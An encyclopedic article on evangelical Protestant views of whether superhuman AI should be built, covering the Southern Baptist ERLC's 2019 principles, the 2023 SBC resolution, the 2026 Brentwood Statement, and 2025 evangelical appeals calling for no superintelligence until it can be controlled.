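# Evangelical Protestant positions on whether superhuman AI should ever be built

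## Who evangelicals are and what the question about superhuman AI is

Evangelicals are Protestant Christians who stress the authority of the Bible, Christ's death as the remedy for human sin, personal conversion, and the duty to share the faith. They belong to many denominations. Since 2019 evangelical churches, agencies and leaders, most of them American, have issued statements, resolutions and open letters on artificial intelligence (AI). Most ask that humans remain accountable for what AI does. Since 2025 a few have gone further and asked that nobody build superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until people know how to control it.

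### Who counts as an evangelical

The word "evangelical" comes from the Greek for "good news". According to *The American Evangelical Story*, a history of the movement, the definition best known among historians is David Bebbington's, from *Evangelicalism in Modern Britain*. Bebbington named four marks: conversionism, the belief that lives need to change; activism, the effort to express the gospel in mission and reform; biblicism, a particular regard for the Bible; and crucicentrism, a stress on Christ's sacrifice on the cross. The National Association of Evangelicals' *What is an Evangelical?* lists the same four and adds that politics and culture do not define the movement. Some historians disagree. Christianity Today's *Who Are Evangelicals?* (2025) notes that Matthew Avery Sutton has argued that the label is political.

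None of the four marks concerns technology, so two people can have all of them and disagree completely about AI. Because biblicism is one of the marks, both will feel obliged to argue from Scripture.

Smietana, writing for Lifeway Research, describes three ways survey researchers identify evangelicals. The simplest is to ask people whether they consider themselves born-again or evangelical, and the others are to sort them by denomination or test their beliefs. Under the belief test that Lifeway and the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) developed in 2015, a respondent must agree strongly with four statements: that the Bible is the highest authority, that encouraging others to trust Christ matters personally, that only the cross removes the penalty of sin, and that salvation comes through trust in Christ alone. Bebbington (2016), in *Defining “Evangelical”*, called it "invaluable"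 that researchers now had such a definition.

Estimates of the evangelical share of Americans range from 7 to 23 percent. Pew Research Center, which sorts people by denomination and uses self-description where the denomination is unclear, found 23 percent, or about 78 million people. The NAE and Lifeway test gave 15 percent, according to Christianity Today (2017), and the polling firm Barna, which sets nine conditions of belief, had found 7 percent a year earlier. Change over time probably explains little of the gap, because Lifeway found that fewer than half of self-described evangelicals pass its belief test.

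The results of a poll on what "evangelicals" think of AI depend heavily on whom the pollster counts as evangelical. Nearly a quarter of the people Pew classifies as evangelical, more than 17 million, never or almost never attend a service, so they are unlikely to have heard a sermon on AI. Race also affects who is counted. A common denominational scheme classifies black Southern Baptists as black Protestants rather than evangelicals, and Gallup for years asked respondents of all races whether they were evangelical but counted only the white ones.

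### Who can speak for evangelicals

Mint's *AI has a god problem* reports that Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI in May 2026. Evangelicals have no pope, as Smietana puts it, and no official institution that defines their theology, so nobody could issue an equivalent for them. Their documents on AI come from bodies with quite different kinds of authority, and some come from individuals whose only authority is their reputation.

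The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with 13.23 million members in 2023. Its congregations govern themselves, and in Article IV of its constitution it promises that it "will never attempt to exercise any authority" over any church. It can pass resolutions, which are statements of opinion that bind no church. "Messengers", the delegates whom churches send to the annual meeting, vote on them. According to The Gospel Coalition's *The FAQS*, church members submit drafts and a committee of ten recommends some of them. Messengers can adopt a draft that the committee passed over only by a two-thirds vote. They cannot use a resolution to instruct the Convention's own agencies, which requires a motion, according to The Baptist Paper's *How SBC resolutions work* (2021).

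Southern Baptists disagree about how well a resolution reflects their members' views. In The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), Richard Land, who headed the Convention's public-policy agency from 1988 to 2013, called resolutions a serious indicator of consensus. Pathway (2023) reported that David Sons, who chaired that year's resolutions committee, told messengers that the best resolutions state Southern Baptist opinion and do not try to shape it. J. Robert White, quoted by the Gospel Coalition, is more sceptical, saying that a resolution represents only the views of the messengers who gathered in one place at one time. The evidence supports White's view. About 12,800 messengers attended in 2023, roughly one for every thousand members, and in 2003 messengers expressed regret for resolutions on abortion that their predecessors had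 passed in the 1970s. A lopsided vote is still evidence of what the more engaged churches thought at the time.

To make a binding rule, messengers amend the constitution, which takes two-thirds votes at two consecutive annual meetings. *Southern Baptists vote to advance a formal ban* (Smith, 2026) reports that a formal ban on churches with women pastors passed the first of these votes in June 2026, 6,028 to 2,026. The constitution contains nothing on AI.

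The Southern Baptist Convention's organization manual gives the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), which Land once led, the job of communicating the Convention's moral positions to the public and to officials. An ERLC statement therefore carries most weight where the Convention's messengers have already voted. The ERLC released its statement on AI in 2019, four years before messengers voted on the subject, and one of the drafters wrote for the ERLC that they "were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals".

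Many Southern Baptists also doubt that the ERLC represents them. In June 2025, messengers voted 3,744 to 2,819 against abolishing it (The Baptist Paper, *Southern Baptists defeat motion to abolish the ERLC*). The following January, Atlanta pastor Jason Dees called for its dissolution, arguing that the political landscape makes effective representation "simply impossible". The trustees approved three commitments that month, two of them meant to rebuild trust (Barkley, 2026, *ERLC trustees release commitment statement, shorten president list*).

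The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) has a broader membership and less control over it. It brings together 40 denominations, not including the SBC, as well as churches, schools and charities. Its board of directors votes on resolutions, including one in 2011 that called for cuts in nuclear arsenals. The Star Tribune reported at the time that the board represented more than 45,000 churches. In a dispute over religious liberty and civil rights, the NAE acknowledged that its board members and their constituencies hold different opinions. Christianity Today's *Annual Convention* (1990) reported that, according to NAE leaders, more evangelicals were outside the association than in it. An NAE statement, such as the one on AI policy issued in October 2026, shows what the leaders of a broad coalition were willing to publish, but member denominations are free to ignore it.

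Walter Kim, the NAE's president, and Johnnie Moore, another evangelical leader, signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their personal signatures commit only the two men. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists them as evangelical leaders and does not name any church body as backing them. The call came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, so the remarks Kim and Moore added in their own words are a better guide to their reasons than the text they signed.

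### AI, general AI and superintelligence

Artificial intelligence is software that does things for which people use intelligence, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but people usually mean a single system that can do most mental work about as well as a capable human. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", and "superhuman AI" is a looser name for the same thing. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it is superhuman at only one task. Speakers blur these terms. For example, Jon Wolfsthal, whom Hardin quotes in support of the 2025 call, writes of AGI but describes a technology that might be smarter and faster than humanity.

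The definition concerns only performance, so a superhuman AI need not be conscious or have a soul. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel has argued that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are (Christian Daily International, *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, 2026). He may well be right, but a machine without any inner life could still plan and argue better than anyone alive.

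Hardin reports that leading experts think superintelligence is less than ten years away. *AI takeover*, an article in the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now, reports that in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above ten per cent. These are individuals' expectations, and no company has committed to a date based on them.

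### Five doctrines

Evangelicals who argue about such a machine draw on a small stock of doctrines, and opposing sides often cite the same one.

The idea of the image of God comes from Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes human beings in his image. Christians conclude from this that every person has a unique standing and worth. Theologians have long disagreed about whether the image consists in capacities such as reason, or in a status or task that God confers regardless of ability. The disagreement used to be fairly academic, but a machine that reasons better than people looks like a rival to them on the capacity view, while on the other view it doesn't affect human worth. Southern Baptists leaned toward the second view in their 2023 resolution on AI, where they grounded human value in bearing God's image and described it as "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society".

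Evangelicals agree that machines do not bear the image of God. The point appears in the National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* and in a November 2026 statement by the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions, which also called AI a tool (Yaffee, 2026, *‘No machine bears the image of God’*). It follows that no machine can acquire a person's moral standing. The doctrine alone does not settle whether people may build a very capable machine.

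Dominion is the rule and care over creation that God gives to human beings in Genesis 1:28. Many Christians read the verse as a charge to invent, which includes farming, healing and making tools. It can also be read as a limit, meaning that people have no right to pass on the rule God gave them. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, used it this way in December 2026 when he said that dominion belongs to humanity and not to robots (The Christian Post, *Gov. Wes Moore frames AI fears in 'biblical terms'*, 2026). A machine that nobody could direct would fit poorly with both readings, because even the charge to invent assumes that inventors keep ruling what they make.

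The Fall is the first humans' disobedience in Genesis 3, which brought sin into the world. Evangelicals hold that it has damaged everything people do, including engineering. John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and defender of Christianity, applied the idea to AI in September 2026. He said its makers are "flawed in their thinking" and that what they make has their flaws, according to Christian Today's *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*. The Fall is as much a reason to distrust the governments that would enforce a ban as to distrust AI companies, so an argument from it is incomplete if it mentions only one of them.

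Reformed Protestants, who follow the tradition of John Calvin, use the term "common grace" for the good things God gives to everyone, believers or not. The biblical example is rain (Matthew 5:45); others are skill, learning and civil order. On this view, a Christian can gratefully accept a cure developed by nonbelievers. Many evangelicals outside the Reformed tradition hold the same idea without using the term. The idea favours accepting AI's benefits, but it can also support regulation, because common grace includes the state's work of restraining evil.

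God's sovereignty over history means that God governs events and will bring them to the end he intends. The messengers of 2023 declared that technology will never "usurp the sovereignty and power of God", and some believers find that calming. The same promised end alarms others. Mint reports that Joseph Hutchinson, pastor of a Baptist congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina, began a sermon on AI from the Book of Revelation and warned his hearers that "AI wants to be God". Anyone who concludes from this doctrine that a machine cannot destroy humanity must also assume that God will prevent this particular disaster without relying on human caution, yet Christians who trust in providence still take precautions such as locking their doors.

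### Four answers

Suppose an AI system could read the whole scientific literature, and could propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results better than any human scientist in any field. Research draws on so many mental skills that such a system would meet the definition of superintelligence or come very close. Suppose also that nobody yet knew how to predict its behaviour or reliably stop it.

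Some evangelicals would build superhuman AI provided that identifiable people answer, morally and legally, for the results. On this view, a company may train the system and hospitals may use the drugs it designs. Human accountability is a weaker requirement than human control, which is the ability to understand, direct and stop a system. A dog's owner can be liable for a bite he could not have prevented. Similarly, if the system designs a compound that poisons a city, prosecutors would know whom to charge, but that would not undo the harm. Defenders of this position can reply that nobody can honestly accept responsibility for what he cannot stop, which brings them close to those who would not build the system yet.

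Those people want a conditional prohibition. Under the 2025 call, the ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. No laboratory could build the universal scientist today, but a program that only predicts protein shapes would stay legal because it is a tool for one job.

Permanent refusal means that superhuman AI should never be built. Someone who holds this view would reject the system even if it had a perfect off switch and a proof of safety, because they object to the system itself. They might object, for example, that it takes over work God gave to people, or that it comes from the old urge "to play God" that Samuel warns about. Warning about that urge is not the same as demanding refusal, since people can also resist it by building more humbly. People who favor permanent refusal would normally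 still accept narrow tools.

The last answer is that no ban is needed, so the laboratory goes ahead under whatever law applies to everyone else. People could hold this view because they trust ordinary courts and regulators, because they trust that God will not let a machine end history, or because they think talk of superhuman machines is hype. In the example, the outcome can look the same as under the first answer, a demand for accountability, since the system gets built in both cases. But a demand for accountability puts a duty on the builder and leaves open whether some things should not be built at all, a question the last answer settles. A church body that calls for accountability and is silent about prohibition has given the first answer, and it would be unfair to count it as saying that no ban is needed.

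## The Southern Baptist position: develop AI and keep humans answerable for it

Southern Baptists have probably made the fullest evangelical case for building AI and holding people responsible for what it does. Most of that case is in the statement of principles the ERLC published in April 2019 and the resolution messengers adopted at the SBC's 2023 annual meeting. Both texts anticipate that machines will outdo humans at some tasks, and they call for care in developing AI without asking anyone to stop.

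### How the ERLC made its 2019 statement

On 11 April 2019, Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director, and Russell Moore, then its president, presented the five-page "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" to a few dozen people in Washington. (Russell Moore is not the Johnnie Moore who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition.) Thacker had developed the statement with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

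Moore wanted churches to think about AI before it was everywhere. In Deseret News' *What faith groups have to add to debates on artificial intelligence*, he said that a new technology "seems to be ridiculous until it's ubiquitous", and recalled an earlier failure, when evangelicals were still debating access to theatres and magazines while the pornography industry moved to the web.

That is a good argument for dealing with superintelligence early, since a machine that nobody can stop would leave no chance to catch up. But Moore's own worries in 2019 were more immediate. In WORLD's *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*, he talked about drivers who would lose their jobs "almost overnight" to driverless cars, and about what unemployment does to men in particular. He also discussed transhumanism, the movement to improve on humanity through technology. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals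 unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he said transhumanism rests on a flawed premise, that machines can replicate consciousness. "That doesn't worry me," he said, but augmented reality and sex robots did.

About 65 people signed at the launch, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). They included J. D. Greear, then the SBC's president, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Michael Horton. Support extended beyond the Convention's own leaders to Jim Daly, president of the ministry Focus on the Family. The ERLC later counted more than 70 signers and reprinted the full text in its 2025 church guide, *The Work of Our Hands*.

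The statement has a preamble and twelve articles. Each article has a paragraph beginning "We affirm" and another beginning "We deny", followed by Bible references. The affirmation states a belief, and the denial rejects an error that contradicts the belief or might be inferred from it. In Article 7, for example, the signers affirm that work is part of God's plan, then deny that a person's worth can be reduced to economic contribution, to reject the inference that the unemployed matter less.

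This format allows signers to object to a technology's development, and in Article 6 they deny that sexual pleasure justifies "the development or use of AI". They wrote nothing comparable about machines more capable than people.

### Dominion, accountability and machines that surpass people

In Article 1, on the image of God, the signers affirm that God gave every human being equal worth, dignity and moral agency. They deny that anyone should ever use technology "to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity alone. One example would be a company putting an AI system in charge of a region's farmland and water, with no person able to overrule it. The wording fits less well when a system escapes its makers' control, because no one is then using it to usurp human dominion.

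The signers make their positive case for AI in Article 2. They affirm that developing AI displays human creativity, and that using it in line with God's will is an example of "obedience to the divine command to steward creation". They add that people "should develop and harness technology" in ways that relieve suffering, which makes invention closer to a duty than a permission. In the article's denial, they say that AI is "not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love" and that no use of it that degrades people is good. Thacker made a similar point at the launch by referring to the golden calf, the idol in Exodus.

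Article 2 may not restrain developers much. Taylor Barkley, a program officer at the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, told Word&Way that he "couldn't agree more" with the sentence about harnessing technology. Barkley advocates "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting people try new technologies without prior approval. Micah Redding, who directed the Christian Transhumanist Association, was also glad that the signers celebrated AI's possibilities, though Moore had criticised transhumanism that same week.

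In Article 3, on accountability, the signers welcome AI as an aid to moral decisions but hold that technology cannot have moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong and answer for it. They deny that "humans can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI "that will ever be created". In their view, people cannot hand over accountability, because God will judge them for "our actions and that of the tools we create", and they should not try to, as a hospital would if it told a bereaved family that the algorithm had decided. Because the article covers every future AI, the makers of a superintelligent system would be just as answerable as the makers of a spam filter. People disagree about whether anyone could really answer for such a system, and therefore about whether the article implies a ban.

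In an explainer published at the launch, the ERLC called machines such as self-driving cars "artificial moral agents", although the signers had just declared that technology "is not a moral agent". The ERLC still concluded, in agreement with Article 3, that humans must decide how a car should behave when a collision is unavoidable.

The signers come closer to demanding human control in Article 10, on war. Any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables "must employ human oversight or review", and legitimate authorities must keep reviewing military AI systems. The "or" weakens the requirement, because an officer could review a strike by reading the log the next morning, without having approved it beforehand. Even then, human agents "bear full moral responsibility for any actions taken by the system".

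In Article 11, the signers call for the public to help shape AI policy instead of leaving the decisions to developers or governments. They also hold that people should never delegate to AI, "even in a highly advanced state", the governing authority that God gave to humans. A city council could presumably ask a superhuman system to draft its budget, provided the council still voted on it. The article therefore bars AI from governing but does not limit its abilities, although a capable enough adviser might end up governing in practice.

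Article 12 is the most relevant of the twelve to superintelligence. The signers affirm that AI will develop in ways people cannot yet imagine, "including AI that will far surpass many human abilities". This falls short of superintelligence, since such a system could still do worse than people at many other tasks. Affirming the forecast does not necessarily mean approving of it, but the signers do not respond by asking for delay or proof of safety. They ask the church to proclaim human dignity and call for "the humane use of AI", and they say they do not fear the future because nothing people create can thwart God's plan.

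The other articles apply the same principles to medicine, bias, sexuality, work, privacy and security. The signers welcome AI for better diagnosis and legitimate policing, and condemn coercive uses of data and the suppression of free expression.

### Why a Southern Baptist would go ahead

Suppose a company could train an AI system to design better drugs than any human chemist. It would have a strong reason to do so under the ERLC's principles, which include a duty to use technology to relieve suffering. The signers call medical advances from AI "expressions of God's common grace" in Article 4. If the company doesn't build the system, sick people go without the better drugs.

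On this view, the danger comes from people. Thacker told the launch audience, according to The Christian Post, that Scripture never condemns the tool itself as evil and that "it is human beings that are evil and sinful and broken". Banning one tool would leave the same people free to misuse others, so it makes more sense to hold them responsible. A law tied to an amount of computing power or a test score can also go out of date within a year, whereas the rule that makers answer for what they make applies to both chatbots and superintelligence.

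The weakest part of the argument is its treatment of sin. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the statement before publication, told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the work of developing AI. His criticism is fair, since the signers give the Fall only half a sentence in Article 2. If people are as broken as Thacker says, some will build dangerous systems even knowing that they will have to answer for them, and a judgement afterwards does not protect the people they harm.

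The argument from suffering is a much stronger case for building a system that designs drugs than for building a machine that outdoes people at everything, because a more limited system might find the same drugs.

### Critics and replies

The most detailed criticism came from Swamidass (2019), an evangelical scientist at Washington University in St. Louis. In *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that his team uses machine learning to study how drugs become toxic and which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. He was encouraged that religious leaders were considering AI but found their document "disappointing".

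He also objected to who had written and signed it. He compared it with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a landmark of modern evangelicalism that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. Most of the ERLC's signers were relatively conservative American Protestants, he wrote, and almost none had expertise in AI. He thought the text often read as if nobody had consulted AI scientists and ethicists, though Parker's review shows that the ERLC consulted at least one practitioner. Other sympathetic readers also found its treatment of technology weak. David Brenner, an attorney and founding member of the group AI and Faith, called it pioneering but "less strong on the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology".

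Swamidass's best-supported objection concerns medical research. In Article 8 the signers call informed consent "requisite" and add that consent alone is not enough. Swamidass pointed out that researchers can ethically waive consent in many kinds of study, and that a rule without exceptions would hold up work that saves lives. His reading is correct, because the article contains no exception. Its broad wording forbids research that the drafters may never have considered.

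Swamidass's objection about self-driving cars was weaker. A Tesla may have to choose between endangering its passengers and hitting a pedestrian, and Swamidass feared that the signers opposed delegating such decisions to a machine, which would risk "unnecessary prohibitions of life-saving technology". Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). He read Article 3 as a statement about blame. He argued that programmers who write a rule for emergencies are making the decision in advance and are responsible for it, even if they leave the rule to be learned from "massive quantities of data".

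Bartlett's reading fits the text better, because in the same article the signers praise AI for "making determinations". It also shows how permissive the position is, since if people can delegate any decision as long as they accept the blame for it, Article 3 places no limit on how much a machine decides. Bartlett acknowledged that AI often leaves the chain of responsibility unclear, especially for consumers. The signers insist that a human is ultimately responsible, but they do not say how to identify that person.

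Swamidass also objected to Article 12's statement that "God alone has the power to create life". He thought it seemed to declare artificial minds either impossible or immoral, and he asked why the signers did not encourage scientific inquiry instead. Moore's remarks to The Christian Post suggest that he, at least, meant that they are impossible. Someone who believes this has no reason to forbid artificial minds. The belief also doesn't rule out superintelligence, since a machine without a mind could still outperform people.

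Thacker responded to some of the criticism nine months after the launch, in the ERLC's *Nine months later*. He wrote that the theological narrowness "was by design" and that the drafters had left things out to keep the document short. He also conceded that some subjects they did include, such as "the possibility of advanced AGI systems", were "not pressing yet". The aim was to give Christians categories for such issues "as they arise in the future".

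In 2019 the statement's principal drafter thought of advanced general AI as a problem for later, and the ERLC's launch explainer noted that general AI did not exist. This is the best evidence of why the statement does not mention a ban. The signers probably did not consider a prohibition and reject it, so it would be unfair to cite them today as opponents or supporters of one.

### The 2023 resolution

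In June 2023, messengers meeting in New Orleans adopted the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. According to McWhorter (2023), in *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI*, an ERLC spokesperson said the resolution made the SBC the first national denomination with a definitive statement on the ethics of AI. It was also the messengers' first endorsement of the general approach, which the ERLC had put forward without their vote in 2019.

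The resolution has nine "Whereas" clauses, which give reasons, and seven clauses that set out what the messengers resolved. The ninth "Whereas" clause quotes the 2019 statement, and much of the rest of the resolution restates it.

| Subject | ERLC statement, 2019 | SBC resolution, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of technology | Human creativity under God's command to steward creation | Gifts from God to "the pinnacle of the created order" |
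| Who answers for AI | Humans, who cannot cede accountability to any AI | Humans, who alone "bear the moral responsibility" |
| The Fall | Half a sentence | A separate clause covering AI's "development and use" |
| Future ability | AI "will far surpass many human abilities" | Technologies will "surpass human ability in particular ways" |
| Commercial motives | No mention of profit | A warning about profit and efficiency "at the grave cost" of dignity |
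| Government | A duty to protect people from harm; no governing authority for AI | A call to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with care |
| War | Human "oversight or review" of lethal action | No mention |
| Limit on capability | None | None |

The messengers partly answered Parker's criticism. They gave the Fall a separate clause, which said that it had damaged the development of AI as well as its use. They also complained that companies often build technology "merely to maximize profit, efficiency, and productivity". A reader could use those two clauses to argue for restraint, because together they describe fallen people building powerful machines for money.

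The messengers resolved to engage AI from "eschatological hope", meaning confidence in how God will bring history to its end, "rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". They called on civic, industry and government leaders to do four things "with the utmost care and discernment", the first of which was to "develop" AI. Another was to "regulate" it, which the signers of 2019 had not asked anyone to do, though they had spoken of public policy. The messengers also said that human dignity must be central to any regulations for "any and all uses" of AI. Rules about uses would apply to what a hospital or an army does with a system, but a laboratory could comply with them while making the system as capable as it liked.

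The messengers' 2023 forecast was milder than the one in the 2019 statement. Its phrase "particular ways" is broad enough to cover tools as simple as a pocket calculator, and the messengers did not name superintelligence or general AI. This is odd, because the subject was no longer obscure. After the vote, Brent Leatherwood, who had become the ERLC's president, said AI was "a hot topic, both in Washington and on the international stage".

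Leatherwood told McWhorter that the resolution would be the cornerstone of the ERLC's advocacy on AI. In his letter to members of Congress, Leatherwood (2024) asked them to "proactively assess and develop policy solutions" that affirm the worth of human beings. He enclosed a book, *The Digital Public Square*, recommended the 2019 principles and offered the agency's help, but he did not endorse a bill or propose a rule.

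He also quoted the resolution in a way that made it sound more political than it is. He wrote in the letter that it calls on policymakers to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies". In the adopted text, that clause begins "We must", and its stated aim is to act before AI has "affected our churches and communities", so the messengers were mainly giving the task to themselves.

Leatherwood had made a similar request of the White House while he was still the ERLC's acting president. ChurchLeaders' *ERLC Issues Urgent Call to Biden Regarding Religious Liberty and Artificial Intelligence* reports that he urged President Biden to consult faith leaders on AI, "including an evangelical representative". Consulting Baptists might lead to stricter rules, but Leatherwood could have asked for consultation whatever he thought about superintelligence.

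### From public policy to the pulpit

In its 2025 guide, the ERLC turned to how churches should use AI. Its research team set out a theological framework and worked through twelve situations a pastor might face. They accept some use of AI in office work, and they accept AI translation for new migrants in a congregation if a human checks the results. They "highly discourage" chatbots as therapists and advise against software that gathers outside information about visitors who fill in a welcome card. Their general rule is that AI may add to what ministers do but must not replace it.

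Only one of the guide's twelve cases concerns someone who builds AI. A church member who owns a technology company wants to train a system on sermons and meeting notes to help pastors with their work. The guide encourages him "in the God-given work he is doing" and favors having more Christians in the industry. It then suggests he ask "should we" and not only "can we", a principle it extends to "all technological innovations including the development of these tools". The guide applies this question to the privacy of staff meetings and the owner's plans for profit, but not to superintelligence, where it would be exactly the right question to ask.

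The position has changed in one respect, in doctrine or at least in emphasis. In 2019 the signers denied that the *use* of AI is morally neutral, which is compatible with Thacker's view that the evil lies in people. By 2025 the ERLC was writing that AI itself "is not a neutral tool", because technology pushes its users toward efficiency and convenience whatever they intend. If a tool can shape people against their intentions, holding the user responsible is not enough, and the tool's design matters too. The ERLC only tells Christians to slow down and think critically, however, and it takes for granted that AI "is here to stay".

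The same outlook appears in Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). Lifeway, the SBC's publishing arm, invited pastors, professors and representatives of every SBC entity to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, in April 2026 and published the resulting statement in June. Thacker was again the principal drafter. Lifeway introduced the statement with a survey showing that most Protestant churchgoers worry about AI's influence on Christianity. The statement addresses that influence, including plagiarised sermons and the privacy of people who confide in a pastor.

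The drafters permanently rule out some uses of AI within the church. They write that AI "should also never replace counseling, personal discipleship, and mentoring", and that nobody should present it as a substitute for missionaries. They reason that ministry is personal by nature, so a machine would be wrong for it however well it performed. A permanent refusal of superintelligence would need the same form of argument, but the drafters apply it only to ministry. They write that God controls the development of AI in general and that "nothing will be created that surprises Him".

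By April 2026, evangelical leaders had signed the six-month-old public call to prohibit superintelligence. The Brentwood drafters took no position on it. Their task was narrower, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought. But when leaders from across the Convention met to discuss AI, they put their effort into sermons and counselling.

### The Convention in 2026

Messengers met in Orlando on 9 and 10 June 2026 and adopted eleven resolutions, on subjects including assisted suicide, immigration, antisemitism and political violence. Judging by the summaries in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026), none was about AI. The closest was a resolution on the physically gathered church "in a Digital Age", in which messengers approved of responsible digital tools but held that these "cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members". Speaking about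 watching church online, Jeremy Pierre, a member of the resolutions committee, said that separating people from one another is "dehumanizing".

The ERLC's president, Evan Lenow, told Misner (2026) in *SBC* that resolutions represent what the messengers believe and want to promote as important. By that measure, AI was not among their priorities in 2026, but they had already adopted a resolution on it three years earlier, and they cannot return to every subject when they pass only about ten resolutions a year.

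AI is also a small part of the agency's lobbying. Arkansas Baptist's *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda* lists nineteen highlighted priorities, from abortion to marijuana, and one is to support efforts to shape AI and technology "that Emphasize Human Dignity". In the accompanying policy brief, the ERLC relies on the 2019 and 2023 texts and says that human dignity "must be at the center of any AI regulation". The brief proposes no limit on how capable AI may become. A separate item on protecting children online also involves AI chatbots and addresses a harm that lawmakers can already see.

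That agenda came out under an interim president, Gary Hollingsworth, and Lenow did not write it. The trustees elected Lenow unanimously on 13 April 2026, according to Arkansas Baptist's *Dr. Evan Lenow Elected to Serve as ERLC President* (2026), and he took office on 1 June. He does not appear to have taken a public position on superintelligence. Lifeway thanks him, along with the presidents of the six Southern Baptist seminaries and several others, for "cooperation and support" with the Brentwood Statement.

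## The 2025 appeals: build AI tools, but no superintelligence until it can be controlled

In May 2025 a group of evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump, urging him to win the AI race but also describing a kind of machine they thought nobody should build. That October two evangelical leaders signed a public demand to prohibit such machines, and in March 2026 both men endorsed a longer declaration containing much the same demand. Johnnie Moore put his name to all three texts. The Future of Life Institute organised the October demand and promoted the other two texts.

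### The letter to President Trump

Moore and Samuel Rodriguez released "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership" on 21 May 2025. Moore (not Russell Moore, who once led the ERLC) is president of the Congress of Christian Leaders. Rodriguez is president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and pastor of a megachurch in Sacramento, California. According to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore, who founded a public relations firm, sat on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign.

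In the full text, the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the signers write admiringly of Trump, calling him "the AI President" and crediting Divine Providence with putting him in place to guide the technology. They describe themselves as "pro-science" and mention the hospitals and universities that Christians founded around the world. As reasons for worry, they cite warnings of massive human suffering from hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment, and a suggestion by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that AI could plausibly end the world.

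The signers add that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary, but they don't develop this objection. It is separate from the danger of losing control, because even a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction could leave people with nothing to do.

The list of signers grew slowly. Perrigo described a letter from two men, and The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* counted about a dozen signers. A week later Fox News counted 18, and the institute's page now lists 32. The best known of those who joined Moore and Rodriguez are Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors, and Doug Clay, General Superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. Clay is the only signer who leads a denomination, though four others list an Assemblies of God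 office or ordination. Nothing suggests that the denomination voted on the letter, so Clay's signature shows only what its most senior official was willing to say.

The other signatures are weaker evidence of evangelical opinion. The institute let Christian leaders add their own names through an online form and invited leaders of other faiths to sign in solidarity. The later signers include a retired Church of England vicar, a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and a man who describes himself as "Christian and father". No signer mentions holding a Southern Baptist office, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals did not sign.

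### What the Future of Life Institute did

The institute hosts the letter and collects the signatures, and its representatives shared the text with journalists, as Perrigo reported. It is less clear who drafted the letter. The sentence welcoming AI tools and rejecting uncontrollable machines closely matches the institute's position. In October, according to Hardin, the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre contrasted the "powerful AI tools" that people want with the smarter-than-human AI that companies are racing to build.

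The passages about winning sound much more like Moore, who made the same points at length to The Christian Post, than like the institute. In 2023 the institute had asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months, so it is unlikely to have chosen, on its own, to tell a president that it doesn't want the AI revolution to slow. The letter was probably a compromise between people who agreed about superintelligence but disagreed about how fast other AI should develop.

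The institute wanted allies beyond computer science, and evangelicals are a large part of Trump's electorate. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another non-profit concerned with AI safety, said that some members of Congress "are really guided by their faith" and that faith leaders therefore have a real impact on them. Evangelicals also gained access to experts. For example, the National Association of Evangelicals recorded a podcast, *AI at the Crossroads*, with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who was the institute's president when the October statement came out.

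Moore has personally defended the appeals' claims several times. An evangelical sceptic might object that a secular lobby wrote the appeals and the ministers made them respectable. There is some truth in that, but it doesn't settle whether the claims are right.

### The council they asked for

In the letter's one practical request, the signers suggest that Trump convene an advisory council, or assign an existing agency or council, to consider "not only what AI CAN do but also what it SHOULD do". They want the group to include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive is not commercial.

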